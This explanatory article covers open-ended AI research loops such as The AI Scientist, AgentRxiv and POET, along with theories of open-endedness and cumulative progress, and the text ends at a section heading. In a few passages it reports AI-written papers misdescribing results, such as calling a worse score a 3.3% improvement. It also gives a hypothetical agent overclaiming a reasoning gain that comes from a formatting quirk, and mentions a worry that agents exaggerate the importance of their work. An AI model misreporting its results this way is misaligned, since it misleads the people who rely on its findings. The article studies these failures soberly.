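# Open-ended AI research loops and cumulative scientific progress

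## What is an open-ended AI research loop?

An open-ended AI research loop is a computer system that does research in repeated cycles, with no fixed endpoint. In each cycle, it proposes an idea, tests it, writes up the result, and stores the write-up where later cycles can read it. Their builders hope that, with enough time or enough copies, the loops will make progress the way a scientific community does, by building on earlier findings. The best-known attempt is The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI and its academic partners released in 2024.

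All these systems are built around a large language model, a neural network that learns from a huge amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. A model that predicts well enough can write essays, answers and working computer code by repeating this step many times. On its own, a language model only produces text. It becomes an agent when someone connects it to software that runs the commands it writes and returns the results as text, which the model uses to choose its next command. The agent can use tools such as a code editor, a search engine and a computer to run experiments on.

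A session is the running history of messages and results that an agent sees while it works. Sessions have a limited length, and VentureBeat quotes the AI company Anthropic as saying that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". Anthropic's engineers get around this by having one session leave written files for the next. A research loop needs a record for the same reason. A human scientist will half remember something they forgot to write down, but an agent starting a new session won't. Unless someone retrains the model, everything that passes from one cycle to the next has to be in an archive, a store of earlier ideas, programs or papers.

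In machine learning, a benchmark is a fixed set of problems with an automatic score, which lets researchers compare methods. MATH-500, for example, is a set of 500 mathematics problems, and *AgentRxiv* (Schmidgall and Moor, 2025) starts from a score of 70.2% on it for the small model GPT-4o mini. An ablation is an experiment that removes one part of a method to see how much that part contributes to the score.

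### One cycle of The AI Scientist

The AI Scientist does research on machine learning, mostly because the experiments run entirely on a computer. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first version, in which a human supplies a template consisting of a small working program that trains a simple model, some plotting code and a blank conference paper. One template deals with diffusion models, which generate data by starting from noise and removing it step by step. It uses tiny datasets of points on a plane that form shapes, including a dinosaur.

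Each cycle begins when the system gives the language model the template and the archive of ideas so far, and prompts it for a new idea. The model adds an experimental plan and scores the idea out of ten for interestingness, novelty and feasibility. In the sixth round of one diffusion run, the model proposed splitting the network into two branches, one for the overall shape and one for fine detail, and letting the network learn how much weight to put on each. It gave the idea 9 for interestingness and 8 for both novelty and feasibility. It then searched Semantic Scholar, an online database of papers, for anything too similar, and judged the idea novel. Most ideas passed this check, which each model applied to its own proposals. Claude Sonnet 3.5, which wrote the best papers, passed 49 of its 51 diffusion ideas.

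A coding assistant named Aider then plans up to five experiments, edits the template to carry out the first, and runs it. If the program crashes or takes too long, Aider gets the error message and can try again up to four times. After each experiment, it takes notes in the style of a lab journal and revises the plan. This went fairly well for the two-branch idea, and on the dinosaur, a measure of the mismatch between generated and real points fell from 0.989 to 0.862.

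The model then fills in the blank paper section by section from the notes and plots, and searches the literature for work to cite in up to 20 rounds. The two-branch idea became an 11-page paper whose main numbers matched the experimental logs, but the text around them was less reliable. It named the wrong graphics chip, a detail the model had no information about. On another dataset the mismatch rose from 0.090 to 0.093, which the paper describes as a 3.3% improvement. Lu and colleagues also found a bug in the code. The branch for fine detail was supposed to work on an enlarged version of the input, but the input was effectively not enlarged.

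In the last step, a language model acts as a peer reviewer. It writes five reviews under the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and merges them into one verdict with a score. Its verdicts match real conference decisions about as well as human reviewers' do, though it accepts more of the papers that humans rejected. It gave the two-branch paper a 5 out of 10 and rejected it. Its review included a request for more detail about the enlargement step but didn't identify the bug.

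A run of about fifty ideas took roughly 12 hours on one machine with eight high-end chips, and each finished paper cost $10 to $15.

The second version, described in *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025), dropped the human template. The model writes its own starting code, and the experiments branch out as a tree instead of following a single line. Each node is one experiment, with its plan, script, results and a note on whether it worked. At every step the system picks several nodes and works on them in parallel. It tries to repair the scripts that crashed and improve the ones that ran, and a language model chooses which of the working ones look most promising.

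This tree search has four stages. The system gets a minimal version running, tunes its settings (the "hyperparameters", such as how fast the network learns), runs the main experiments, and finishes with ablations. The best node from each stage becomes the starting point for the next, so the main experiments build on code that was debugged and tuned in earlier stages. But this progress accumulates only within a single paper, and the search ends when the paper is finished.

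### What the team showed, and what it proposed

The final step would turn this pipeline into a loop, with the finished paper and its review going into the archive and the next ideas starting from there. Lu and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the process can "in principle" repeat, adding to a growing archive of knowledge as the human scientific community does. When Sakana AI announced the same work, it dropped the qualifier and wrote that the process "is repeated".

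In practice, Lu and colleagues departed from their design and didn't close the loop. To run more work in parallel, they generated ideas without waiting for reviews of the finished papers to reach the archive, so each new idea could take account of earlier ideas but not of their reviews. They report that the average review score didn't drop as a result, which suggests that feeding the reviews back wasn't improving the papers much, at least with 2024 models and such a coarse score. Their suggestions for future work include letting the system follow up on its own best ideas, as a human research group would.

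The best-known result is also about single papers. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), published in Nature in March, covers both versions. For the main test, the team submitted three papers from the template-free version to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a top machine-learning conference, with the organisers' permission. The reviewers knew that some of the workshop's 43 submissions came from an AI, but not which ones. One paper scored 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.33, which was above the bar for acceptance. The other two fell short. The team then withdrew the successful paper, as arranged beforehand.

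The paper suited the workshop, which specialised in negative results. It tested whether a neural network gets better at handling new combinations of familiar parts if training penalises sudden changes in how the network represents successive inputs. On made-up arithmetic expressions, the penalty brought no significant gain and sometimes made performance worse. When Yamada and colleagues later checked the code, they found that about 57% of the test data overlapped with the training data. They don't list this problem among the reviewers' complaints.

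Humans also chose which ideas to pursue and which papers to submit. The system generated about forty ideas in two batches, and the team picked three. Each idea went through the whole pipeline several times, with different random starting points, and people read the resulting manuscripts and submitted the best one for each idea. Nobody edited the text, code or results. Yamada and colleagues say they wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one paper that survives peer review, and left the question of how often it could do so for later.

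The workshop accepted one of the three papers. It accepted 70% of all submissions, against 32% for the main conference, so it would have accepted about two of three typical submissions. Jodi Schneider, an information scientist quoted in Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*, thought a mediocre graduate student could have done the same. Jeff Clune, one of the senior researchers on the project, told the magazine that the papers "are okay but not great". He put the cost of one at around $140.

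The mediocrity of these papers shouldn't be given too much weight, because 2025 models wrote them, and Lu and colleagues found that the automated reviewer's scores rose steadily with the release date of the underlying model. Scores also rose when the tree search ran more experiments per paper. But both findings concern the quality of individual papers, not whether a loop's hundredth paper gains anything from the other ninety-nine. Looking back in 2026, Sakana AI described two phases of the project: showing that a machine could produce a whole paper, and getting one past human reviewers.

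In *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research*, a UBC Computer Science news item on the Nature paper, Clune said that "with additional research" the system could become the basis for communities of AI agents, in which each discovery could build on earlier ones. Cumulative research was therefore still a plan for The AI Scientist in March 2026.

### Three ways to close the loop

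Other groups have fed results back into the next cycle, but in quite different ways, so evidence about one arrangement doesn't necessarily apply to the others.

The simplest loop uses one agent and one metric. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, set an agent to work on the code that trains a small language model. Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, reports that it ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that sped up the training. Karpathy then applied those changes to a somewhat larger model, which trained 11% faster. The setup consists of a single file that the agent may edit, a single metric to improve, and a time limit for each experiment. This makes it a scored task, meaning that every attempt is automatically given a number for how good it is. The archive can be little more than the current best version of the file and a log of what the agent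 has tried.

Some critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, an older family of methods that tune machine-learning systems automatically. He replied that those methods were far weaker because they had no language model that could write arbitrary code and learn from previous experiments. Either way, 630 lines of code scored by a single number cover only a small part of science. Karpathy seems to agree, and he sees the next step as many agents working together to emulate a research community rather than a single PhD student.

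In a second arrangement, many agents share an archive. Schmidgall and Moor criticized earlier systems, including The AI Scientist, for working in isolation, and built a preprint server for agents, modelled on the websites where human scientists post papers before peer review. Groups of agents, called "laboratories", upload their reports to the server and can search for and read one another's reports while planning their own work. In one experiment, a single laboratory wrote 40 papers in a row, reading five earlier agent-written papers and five from the ordinary literature for each one. The goal was still a benchmark score, on MATH-500. In Karpathy's setup, an improvement stays in the file whether or not the agent understands it, but with a preprint server, the next agent has to find the right paper, understand it, and decide whether to believe it.

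In the hardest arrangement, agents work on unscored questions, which have no automatic score to show which result is better. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) studies agents working on such questions, including whether a network that learned to play a box-pushing puzzle forms internal plans. The paper's system, Station, typically runs six agents at a time, built on models from different companies. The agents choose their own directions, run experiments and publish papers internally for the other agents to read.

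Du and Chung give an example of why a score is so hard to find here. You can describe a circuit inside a neural network with perfect accuracy by listing every weight and computation in it, but researchers would value that far less than an explanation of how the circuit works. No simple metric captures the difference. Du and Chung also worry that agents without a metric will switch to easier questions and then exaggerate their importance. They call problems that lack a metric "open-ended tasks", which differs slightly from using "open-ended" to describe a process that has no end.

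The main question about all of these loops is whether they make cumulative progress as they keep running. Later results may build on earlier ones and take less work to reach than they would have from scratch. The loop may instead stall, repeat earlier work, and carry its mistakes into everything that follows.

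## What does "open-ended" mean, and has any artificial system managed it?

Writers on AI research use "open-ended" in at least three senses, and it's easy to mistake evidence of one for evidence of another. The oldest sense comes from artificial life, a field whose researchers try to recreate lifelike processes in software. They call a process open-ended if it never stops producing new things. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of language-model agents in a simulated ecology, still uses the word this way but adds the condition that the outcomes grow more complex.

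Du and Chung use "open-ended" for research questions that have no metric. Others extend it to scored tasks where nobody knows the best possible answer. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) includes FunSearch among its examples of open-ended systems. FunSearch evolves computer programs to find new results in mathematics and scores each one automatically.

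None of these implies the others. An agent can spend a single afternoon on a question without a metric, and a loop can raise one score for years without producing anything a scientist would call new. To claim that a loop will keep making discoveries for as long as it runs, one needs evidence about the process, preferably from very long runs, whereas the claim that agents can do science beyond tuning requires evidence from unscored questions. A loop that beats the best known score on some task shows that the old record wasn't the limit, but this doesn't establish whether the loop would keep going or whether it could work without a score.

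### Surprising but learnable

Researchers haven't agreed on a definition even for open-ended processes, as *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) acknowledges. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning Problems for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple one, in which an observer considers a process open-ended if, at any time, it will still produce something new to that observer. This definition is very permissive. A program that prints 1, 2, 3 and so on would meet it, as long as the observer treats each number they haven't seen before as new.

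Hughes and colleagues ask for more. Suppose a system produces a sequence of artefacts, which could be papers, programs or aircraft designs. An observer studies the first t of them and then tries to predict a later one, number T. Let L(t, T) be the expected error of that prediction. The system is novel for this observer if, for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ > T such that

L(t, T′) > L(t, T).

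In words, if the observer stopped learning today, there would always be something further ahead that they'd find even harder to predict. The system is learnable if, for every T and all t < t′ < T,

L(t′, T) < L(t, T).

The more of the sequence the observer has seen, the better they can predict any given later artefact. A system is open-ended for that observer if it is both novel and learnable. The program that counts upwards is not open-ended, because after a few numbers the observer can predict all the rest.

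The definition leaves the observer to decide whether the artefacts are interesting. The observer does this by choosing which errors count, and has to choose before seeing the system. In one of the paper's examples, a research student ignores the font of a paper but pays close attention to a method that beats the previous best.

White noise, such as television static, fails the novelty requirement even though no one can predict the next frame. An observer soon learns that every pattern is equally likely, and from then on frame one million is no harder to predict than frame ten. If someone instead keeps switching the television to a new random pattern unrelated to the earlier ones, the observer may be surprised at every switch. But having watched the earlier patterns doesn't help the observer predict the next one, so this system isn't learnable.

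Whether an engine that improves by playing against itself is open-ended depends on the observer. AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go this way, looks open-ended to an expert, because later versions make moves that surprise even experts, and human Go players have improved by studying such moves. It would not look open-ended to an observer who already knew perfect play and judged each version by its results against that play, because they would never be surprised. Nor would it to an average player, who would be surprised but would at some point stop learning anything because the moves had become too strange to copy.

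There is also a limit to how much a chess engine can improve, because chess has a finite number of positions and therefore a best way to play. Hughes and colleagues allow for this by calling a system "finitely" open-ended if it meets the conditions up to some time horizon. An engine can also surprise experts without having explored the whole game. Other researchers found strategies, simple enough for amateurs to learn, that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero at Go.

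Human science does well on this test, as expected, since the definition was meant to include it. A student who knows only Newtonian mechanics will find Maxwell's equations hard to predict, quantum mechanics harder, and modern particle physics harder still. Reading the earlier papers makes the later ones easier to predict. Taken literally, though, the learnability condition is too strict for any real science, because a single misleading paper that made the next one harder to predict would violate it. Hughes and colleagues recognise this and suggest a weaker version that allows occasional exceptions.

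Memory is another difficulty. In one thought experiment, someone reads ever more advanced Wikipedia articles. If they have forgotten what a derivative is by the time they reach the chain rule, having once read about it doesn't help. Human knowledge keeps growing partly because people compress it into forms they can remember and teach. A research loop has the same problem with its archive, because stored results don't help if later steps can't use them.

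Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that an agent could satisfy this definition by continually producing novel and learnable behaviour without ever acquiring information that improves its performance. They work with bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action, receives a reward, and learns which actions yield higher rewards. They define the "bit-equivalent" of a reward level as the smallest amount of information about the environment that an agent needs to achieve that level on average. They call an environment open-ended if some agent can keep the bit-equivalent of its reward growing in proportion to time.

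Most standard bandit problems are not open-ended. If you have ten slot machines, then however complicated their payouts are, you only need to learn which one to play, and that takes at most about 3.3 bits. Zhu and Van Roy built an open-ended example with an endless row of switches, each of which adds or subtracts a random amount from your score when it's on. The average switch lowers your score by one point and only about one in six is worth turning on, so you can't turn them all on. But there is always another good switch to find, and finding it always lets you raise your score.

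I'd expect most people to prefer this definition for scored tasks, because it rules out endless novelty that leads nowhere.

 But it needs a reward to work with. For unscored questions, there's still no way around an observer who decides what counts as interesting.

### Digital organisms

Artificial-life researchers first tried to achieve open-endedness by imitating nature. In the early 1990s the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulated computer full of small programs that copy themselves, with occasional mutations, and compete for processor time and memory. Tierra has no target or score, and programs that copy themselves successfully become more common. In several runs parasites appeared, other programs became immune to them, and new parasites followed.

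Tierra eventually stops producing anything new, and so do similar systems. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) reports the same problem in Avida, a later world of self-copying programs, and in PolyWorld, where simulated creatures developed flocking and foraging before innovation slowed.

It can be hard to tell when a world like this has stopped innovating, because mutation keeps producing new programs, useful or not. In the 1990s Mark Bedau, Norman Packard and their colleagues developed statistics to distinguish lasting novelty from this constant turnover. Each component of the system, such as a particular genotype, has an activity counter that keeps rising while the component survives. The researchers then run a "neutral shadow" of the same world, with the same number of births and deaths at the same times, but with the individuals that reproduce or die chosen at random. If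 a component builds up far more activity than the shadow would produce, it probably survived because it was useful.

A system passes the test for unbounded evolution if useful activity of this kind keeps growing. The fossil record passed, while a model similar to Tierra did not. An artificial world called Geb later passed too, but Lehman and Stanley point out that its results don't seem to come near the diversity or complexity of natural evolution. Either Geb is open-ended in an uninteresting way, or the test misses something people care about.

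### Novelty search and the deceptive maze

Lehman and Stanley took a more direct route. To keep producing new behaviour, they rewarded new behaviour and nothing else.

In their best-known experiment, Lehman and Stanley evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. The usual method scores each robot by how close it ends up to the exit, then breeds from the high scorers. This goes wrong if the maze has dead ends near the exit. Robots that drive into a dead end score well, while robots that start down the correct route, which at first leads away from the exit, score badly. Lehman and Stanley call such a problem deceptive.

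Novelty search scores each robot by where it stops, regardless of how close that is to the exit. The score is the average distance from that point to the nearest stopping points of other robots, including those in an archive of earlier novelties. If the score is high enough, the new robot joins the archive. Once a few robots have stopped in a corner, another robot that stops there scores almost zero, so the search spreads out.

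On the harder of two mazes, novelty search found a solution in 39 of 40 runs, compared with 3 for the usual method and 4 for choosing parents at random. On the easier maze, novelty search and the usual method always succeeded, but novelty search needed about 18,000 attempts on average, against 56,000 for the usual method. Novelty search didn't need a large archive, and solved the hard maze in all 40 runs when the researchers kept only the 250 most recent entries.

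Then they removed two of the outer walls, so that robots could wander off into empty space. Novelty search solved this version in 5 of 100 runs and the usual method in 2, not a significant difference. To reach a new stopping point in the closed maze, a robot has to learn to get around walls, but in the open one it can drive off in a slightly different direction each time. So novelty search depended on walls to make new behaviour roughly the same as useful behaviour.

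### The stepping-stone argument

Stanley and Lehman used results like these to argue more broadly that ambitious achievements depend on a chain of earlier discoveries, or stepping stones, that usually look nothing like the end result. A search that keeps only what resembles its goal will therefore throw away the discoveries it needs, and the problem gets worse as the goal gets more distant. In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (2011), they suggest that pursuing a fixed objective may limit what a search can achieve.

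In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, Stanley and Lehman note that jazz and blues led to rock and roll although nobody had rock and roll as an objective. They also cite the microwave oven, which came out of research on radar and not from people trying to heat food. Nobody arrived at the computer by making a faster abacus, because it needed vacuum tubes and electricity, which scientists had developed for unrelated purposes.

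An obvious weakness of these examples is hindsight. We remember radar because something came of it, and we don't have a list of the curiosities that led nowhere. The examples also don't show that people should work without objectives, since radar engineers had definite objectives, even though the microwave oven wasn't one of them. The history supports a more modest lesson, which is that researchers should pursue many different goals, keep the by-products, and check whether they're useful for something else.

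A search without a goal can also be little better than wandering at random, as the maze without outer walls shows. Lehman and Stanley reply that most real tasks have built-in constraints. Physics, for example, limits how a robot can move. In a second experiment, with a simulated two-legged robot, novelty search produced walkers that got significantly further than those from a search that rewarded distance. That's encouraging for robots, but a research loop that writes papers has far fewer constraints, and it can always produce another paper that differs trivially from the last.

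### MAP-Elites and POET

Later systems put quality back in. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, introduced MAP-Elites, a method that keeps many different good solutions instead of one best solution. Suppose you want to design fast robots. You choose some features you care about, such as height and weight, and divide them into ranges to make a grid. The algorithm then works as follows:

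1. Generate some random designs, measure each one's speed, height and weight, and put it in the matching cell of the grid. If two designs land in the same cell, keep the faster one.
2. Pick a filled cell at random, copy its design and change the copy slightly.
3. Measure the new design and find its cell.
4. If the cell is empty, or if the new design is faster than the one already there, store the new design.
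5. Repeat from step 2 for as long as you like.

A slow, heavy robot can survive here as long as it's the best of its kind, and a modified copy of it may turn out to be an excellent light robot. The method therefore collects stepping stones, but it also scores them. The grid limits the process because the user fixes the features in advance. Once every reachable cell contains the best possible design, there's nothing left to find.

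*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) addressed this with an algorithm that invents problems as well as solutions. POET trains simulated two-legged walkers on obstacle courses, starting with an untrained walker on an easy course. Every so often it takes a course whose walker is doing well and makes altered copies, with taller stumps, wider gaps or rougher ground. It discards the copies that are too easy or too hard for the current walkers and keeps the most novel of the rest. Meanwhile, each walker trains on its own course. POET also regularly tests walkers on each other's courses, and if one does better than the walker training there, a copy of it takes over that course.

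One of these transfers began with a walker that had learned to shuffle along a flat course without fully standing up. POET put a copy on a new course with small stumps, where it stumbled until it learned to stand and jump. POET then copied the improved walker back to the flat course, where it scored 349 after more training. The original walker reached only 309 with the same amount of computation.

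When Wang and colleagues switched off transfers, POET solved none of the "extremely challenging" courses. Training a new walker directly on POET's courses also failed badly, with best scores of 24 and 19 on two courses where success required 230. Training a walker on steadily harder versions of the target course worked for many of the easier targets but not for the difficult ones, even with as much computation as POET had used.

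These comparisons favour POET because the researchers chose the test courses from those it had already solved. They admit that POET can't guarantee reaching a target chosen in advance. Even so, the same training method that failed on its own succeeded when it could start from walkers that had learned on other courses.

### Why POET levelled off

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020), in *Enhanced POET*, wanted to know how long this could continue, so they needed a way to measure progress in a system without a goal. They counted the new courses that POET both created and solved. Each course had to be neither too easy nor too hard for the walkers produced at any earlier point in the run, and some walker had to solve it eventually. These conditions exclude impossible courses and ones that earlier walkers could already manage. Since the total can't fall, the test of continued progress is whether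 it keeps rising.

The original POET levelled off after about 20,000 iterations because it described each course with a short list of numbers, such as stump height and gap width, and gradually ran out of new combinations worth trying.

*Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) recounts a scheme by Banzhaf and colleagues that distinguishes three kinds of change. Variation fits the existing model of a system, innovation requires a change to the model, and transformation requires a change to the language the model is written in. Only innovation and transformation count towards open-endedness. By that standard, a taller stump in the original POET is only variation, and the system could not produce a new kind of obstacle.

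The enhanced version replaces the list of numbers with small neural networks that generate the terrain and can grow more complex over time. Since there are no longer any stump heights to compare, it recognises novelty by ranking the walkers on each course, and treats a course as novel if the ranking is unusual. A walker that keeps one leg raised wastes energy on flat ground and comes last there, but it may come first on a course full of stumps.

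With these changes, the count was still rising when the experiment ended after 60,000 iterations, which took about 12 days on 750 processor cores. Growth slowed slightly after 30,000 iterations because harder courses took longer to solve. Wang and colleagues expect the count to level off eventually, since a two-legged walker can physically cross only so many kinds of ground. They attribute this limit to the walker's world and describe the algorithm itself as arguably unbounded. That may be right, but testing it would require a world without such a limit.

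Hughes and colleagues discuss AdA, an agent that learned to play games in a much bigger world, a simulated 3D environment with 25 billion possible tasks. Its novelty began to level off too, after about a month of training. Larger agents and more varied tasks helped, which suggests that both the agent's capacity and the environment were limits.

### Language models as judges of what is interesting

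In a richer world, an algorithm has to choose among an unlimited number of possible tasks, and most of them are boring. A common approach is to pick tasks on which the agent is improving. But *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) points out that an agent could improve forever at arranging silverware in slightly different ways. Formulas for novelty have a similar flaw, since an algorithm can raise its score with solutions that differ only superficially.

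Their alternative was to ask a language model. It was trained on a vast amount of human writing, much of it about what people find interesting or dull, so it may have learned to distinguish the two in a way that nobody has managed to put into a formula.

They tested this in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The task list contained 15 tasks that the researchers considered interesting, 90 boring variations such as collecting a particular number of pieces of wood, and 1,023 that were impossible for the agent. GPT-3 classified tasks as worth learning next or boring, based on what the agent could already do, and the system made the boring ones a thousand times less likely to come up. The agent learned 82 tasks this way, including 14 of the 15 interesting ones. It learned 55, including 9 interesting ones, when tasks were chosen by improvement alone, and 4 when they were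 chosen at random.

The result is a clear win, but the test of judgement was fairly easy. The boring tasks were near-copies of the interesting ones, and the researchers had decided in advance which were which. Recognising that collecting five pieces of wood is much like collecting four doesn't require the taste a scientist needs to pick a research topic. A further experiment in a simulated kitchen was closer to the real problem, because GPT-4 invented the tasks itself and wrote code to check whether the agent had completed them. The agent again learned more tasks than it did with the other methods.

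### What research loops borrowed

Artificial systems have been open-ended, but only for a limited time and to a suitable observer. No finite run could prove that a system would continue forever, and the systems above either levelled off or stopped while still in a small world. Research loops have at least one advantage over them. An agent that can write any program isn't limited to stumps and gaps, so it shouldn't run out of possible experiments the way POET ran out of courses.

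Jeff Clune worked on MAP-Elites, POET and OMNI before The AI Scientist, which helps explain the resemblance. The link is easiest to see in OMNI's successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which keeps an archive of tasks deliberately modeled on a scientific literature. The system proposes a new task based on a few related ones, then compares it with the most similar tasks in the archive. It adds the new task if a language model rates it as interestingly new.

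The idea stage of The AI Scientist is close to this, with papers in place of tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that modifies its own code, also keeps an archive of earlier versions to branch from.

The AI Scientist, however, has no equivalent of POET's transfer step, which tries a solution to one problem on many others and keeps it wherever it works better. It also lacks a measure like POET's count of courses created and solved. The number of finished papers is not a substitute, because it goes up whether or not a paper contains anything new.

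## How would one recognise cumulative progress?

Progress is cumulative only if later results depend on earlier ones and would have taken more work to reach without them. If a research loop's results are better after a month, it may have built on its own work, or it may have made hundreds of unrelated attempts, one of which happened to turn out well near the end. Researchers who study human culture have worked on a similar problem for decades, because they want to know what people do that other animals don't.

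### The ratchet

The psychologist Michael Tomasello compared human culture to a ratchet, a toothed wheel that can turn in only one direction. Someone invents a crude version of a tool and others copy it, perhaps unchanged for generations. Then someone improves it, and others copy the improvement. The group doesn't slip back to the old version, so the next inventor starts from the better one.

Mesoudi and Thornton (2018), in *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, reviewed the competing definitions of this process and found four core criteria in all of them:

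1. Someone changes a behaviour, or a product of behaviour such as a tool.
2. Others learn the change.
3. The change improves performance.
4. The first three steps repeat, so that performance keeps improving.

An inventor who dies without teaching anyone fails the second criterion. Fashions in first names fail the third, because people copy names from each other but the new names are no better. Meerkat pups fail the fourth. They learned from adults to eat hard-boiled eggs, which experimenters had introduced, but no meerkat improved the technique.

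Homing pigeons pass all four. In an experiment by Sasaki and Biro, one pigeon learned a route home over 12 flights and then flew it 12 times with an inexperienced partner. The researchers kept replacing the more experienced bird with a new one, for five "generations". These chains developed shorter routes than single birds or fixed pairs that had made the same journey repeatedly.

So the core criteria are fairly easy to meet. The pigeons were improving only their route, and could never do better than the most efficient one. An agent that tunes one program for one score is in much the same position.

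Mesoudi and Thornton also list extended criteria, which describe things human culture does that nobody has yet seen in other animals. Some skills depend on others, as calculus depends on arithmetic. One line of tools can branch into several, and inventors can combine ideas from separate lines. People may find a new use for an invention, as they did when iron hinges from cathedral and castle doors ended up on ships' rudders. An invention may also create a new problem, as the car did for tyre makers. Mesoudi and Thornton suspect that the extended criteria explain human success better than the core criteria do. *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena* similarly distinguishes making better use of phenomena that people already exploit from finding new ones.

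Of the extended criteria, dependence matters most for a research loop. If a loop writes forty papers that each make a small improvement to the same starting point, it could have written them in any order, because none builds on another.

### What counts as an improvement

A shorter route is clearly an improvement, but it's harder to say what makes one scientific theory better than another. Dellsén's *Scientific Progress* uses the history of the atom as an example. John Dalton thought atoms were indivisible. J.J. Thomson found that they contain electrons, Ernest Rutherford found that most of their mass sits in a nucleus, and Niels Bohr's model restricted how the electrons can move. Most people would call each step progress, even though all four theories were, strictly speaking, false.

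Science can therefore accumulate without keeping every result. A loop that overturns one of its own papers may be making progress, as Rutherford did when he overturned Thomson's model of the atom, provided it needed the earlier paper to reach the new result.

Philosophers have four main accounts of what improves when science progresses. Alexander Bird's answer is knowledge. On his account, a new claim counts as progress if it's true, scientists believe it, and the evidence justifies their belief, so a lucky guess doesn't count. The French physicist René Blondlot announced the discovery of "N-rays" based on very unreliable observations, and Bird argues that this wouldn't have been progress even if N-rays had existed.

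Karl Popper and Ilkka Niiniluoto instead judge progress by closeness to the truth, which allows one false theory to improve on another. Popper's definition turned out to be unable to compare two false theories, so Niiniluoto measures how far a theory's description of the world is from the actual world. By this standard, learning something true can take someone further from the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Progress* (2002) gives the example of someone who wrongly believes that there are either 9 or 20 planets, and then learns, correctly, that there are either 8 or 20. Combining the two, they conclude that there are 20, which is further from the truth than their original belief. An agent that combines a sound new result with a false one from its archive could go wrong in the same way.

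Larry Laudan defines scientific progress without reference to truth. On his account, science progresses when its theories solve more problems, or more important ones, and leave fewer unsolved. Scientists judge this by the standards of their own research tradition. Bird objects that this counts solutions to problems that don't exist as progress. The medieval scholar Nicole d'Oresme believed that hot goat's blood could split diamonds, so a theory that explained how would count as progress by his standards.

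Dellsén thinks scientists make progress when their understanding increases, meaning they can correctly explain or reliably predict more of the world than before. Suppose they discover that out-of-hospital births in Berlin rise when there are more storks around the city. If the correlation is spurious, they've gained some knowledge but no understanding.

These accounts disagree about a kind of result that a research loop might easily produce. Suppose an agent adds the line "check your answer before finishing" to the prompt, the instructions that a language model receives. The model's score on a mathematics benchmark rises from 70% to 73%, and the rise is repeatable. But the score rises only because the extra line makes the model lay out its answers in the format that the marking program requires. The model is no better at mathematics, yet the agent writes a paper claiming that checking improves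 the model's reasoning.

For Laudan this is progress, because the loop's goal was to raise the score, and it did. Bird would count one small piece of knowledge as progress, that this line raises this score, as long as the agent had run enough tests to justify the belief. The claim about reasoning is false, so it adds no knowledge. For Niiniluoto it depends on the question, because the agent is closer to the truth about what the line does to the score but has gone from no answer to a wrong one about why. His measure can rank a wrong answer below complete ignorance. Dellsén would see very little progress, perhaps just the ability to predict scores on similar tests. Understanding would advance when someone noticed the role of the formatting, although that discovery wouldn't raise the score.

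Scored tasks build in something like Laudan's standard, because whoever chooses the score decides which problem counts. That standard is adequate when a higher score is the only goal, as it may be in engineering, but when the aim is to learn about the world, the score is only an indicator of progress. Niiniluoto distinguishes real progress from apparent progress, which is judged on the available evidence. A step can look like progress for years before someone finds a flaw, such as a formatting problem.

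### When a group loses what it knew

Even with a clear standard of improvement, a group can lose skills faster than it gains them. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, Henrich (2004) modelled this mathematically to explain Tasmania's archaeological record. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. By the time Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more. The Tasmanians' ancestors had made bone tools, but these disappeared from the record more than 3,000 years ago.

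In the model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most copies are worse than the original, but through luck or experiment a few turn out better, and the next generation copies the best of those. The average skill changes in each generation by

Δz̄ = −α + β(0.577 + ln N).

Here z̄ is the average skill, and α is how far the most common kind of copy falls short of the original, so it's large for skills that are hard to learn. β is the spread of the copies. N is the number of people who learn from one another, and ln N is its natural logarithm. The number 0.577 is Euler's constant. It comes from the Gumbel distribution, the lopsided bell curve that Henrich uses for the copies.

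The formula adds three terms to get the change in the group's average. The best person is on average β ln N above the group's mean. The most common copy is α below that person. The average copy is 0.577β above the most common one because the curve has a long tail on the high side.

The skill holds steady when the change is zero, which happens at

N = e^(α/β − 0.577).

If α/β is 3, this gives 11.3, so a group needs at least 12 learners to avoid losing the skill. If α/β is 5, it gives 83.3, so the group needs 84. A population that shrinks from 1,000 to 50 would keep improving at the easier skill while slowly losing the harder one. Henrich sees this pattern in Tasmania, where stone tools improved a little as more complex technologies vanished.

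Adding learners also brings diminishing returns. Going from 10 learners to 100 adds 2.3β to the change per generation, and so does going from 1,000 to 10,000.

The analogy with research loops is imperfect, because a computer can copy a program exactly. Both α and β are then zero, so copying by itself brings neither loss nor gain. The model fits better when an agent has to read a paper, work out the idea and apply it to something else. Variety then helps, because a larger β lowers the number of learners needed. A thousand copies of the same language model that all misread a paper in the same way would count as far fewer than a thousand learners.

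### The dispute over Henrich's model

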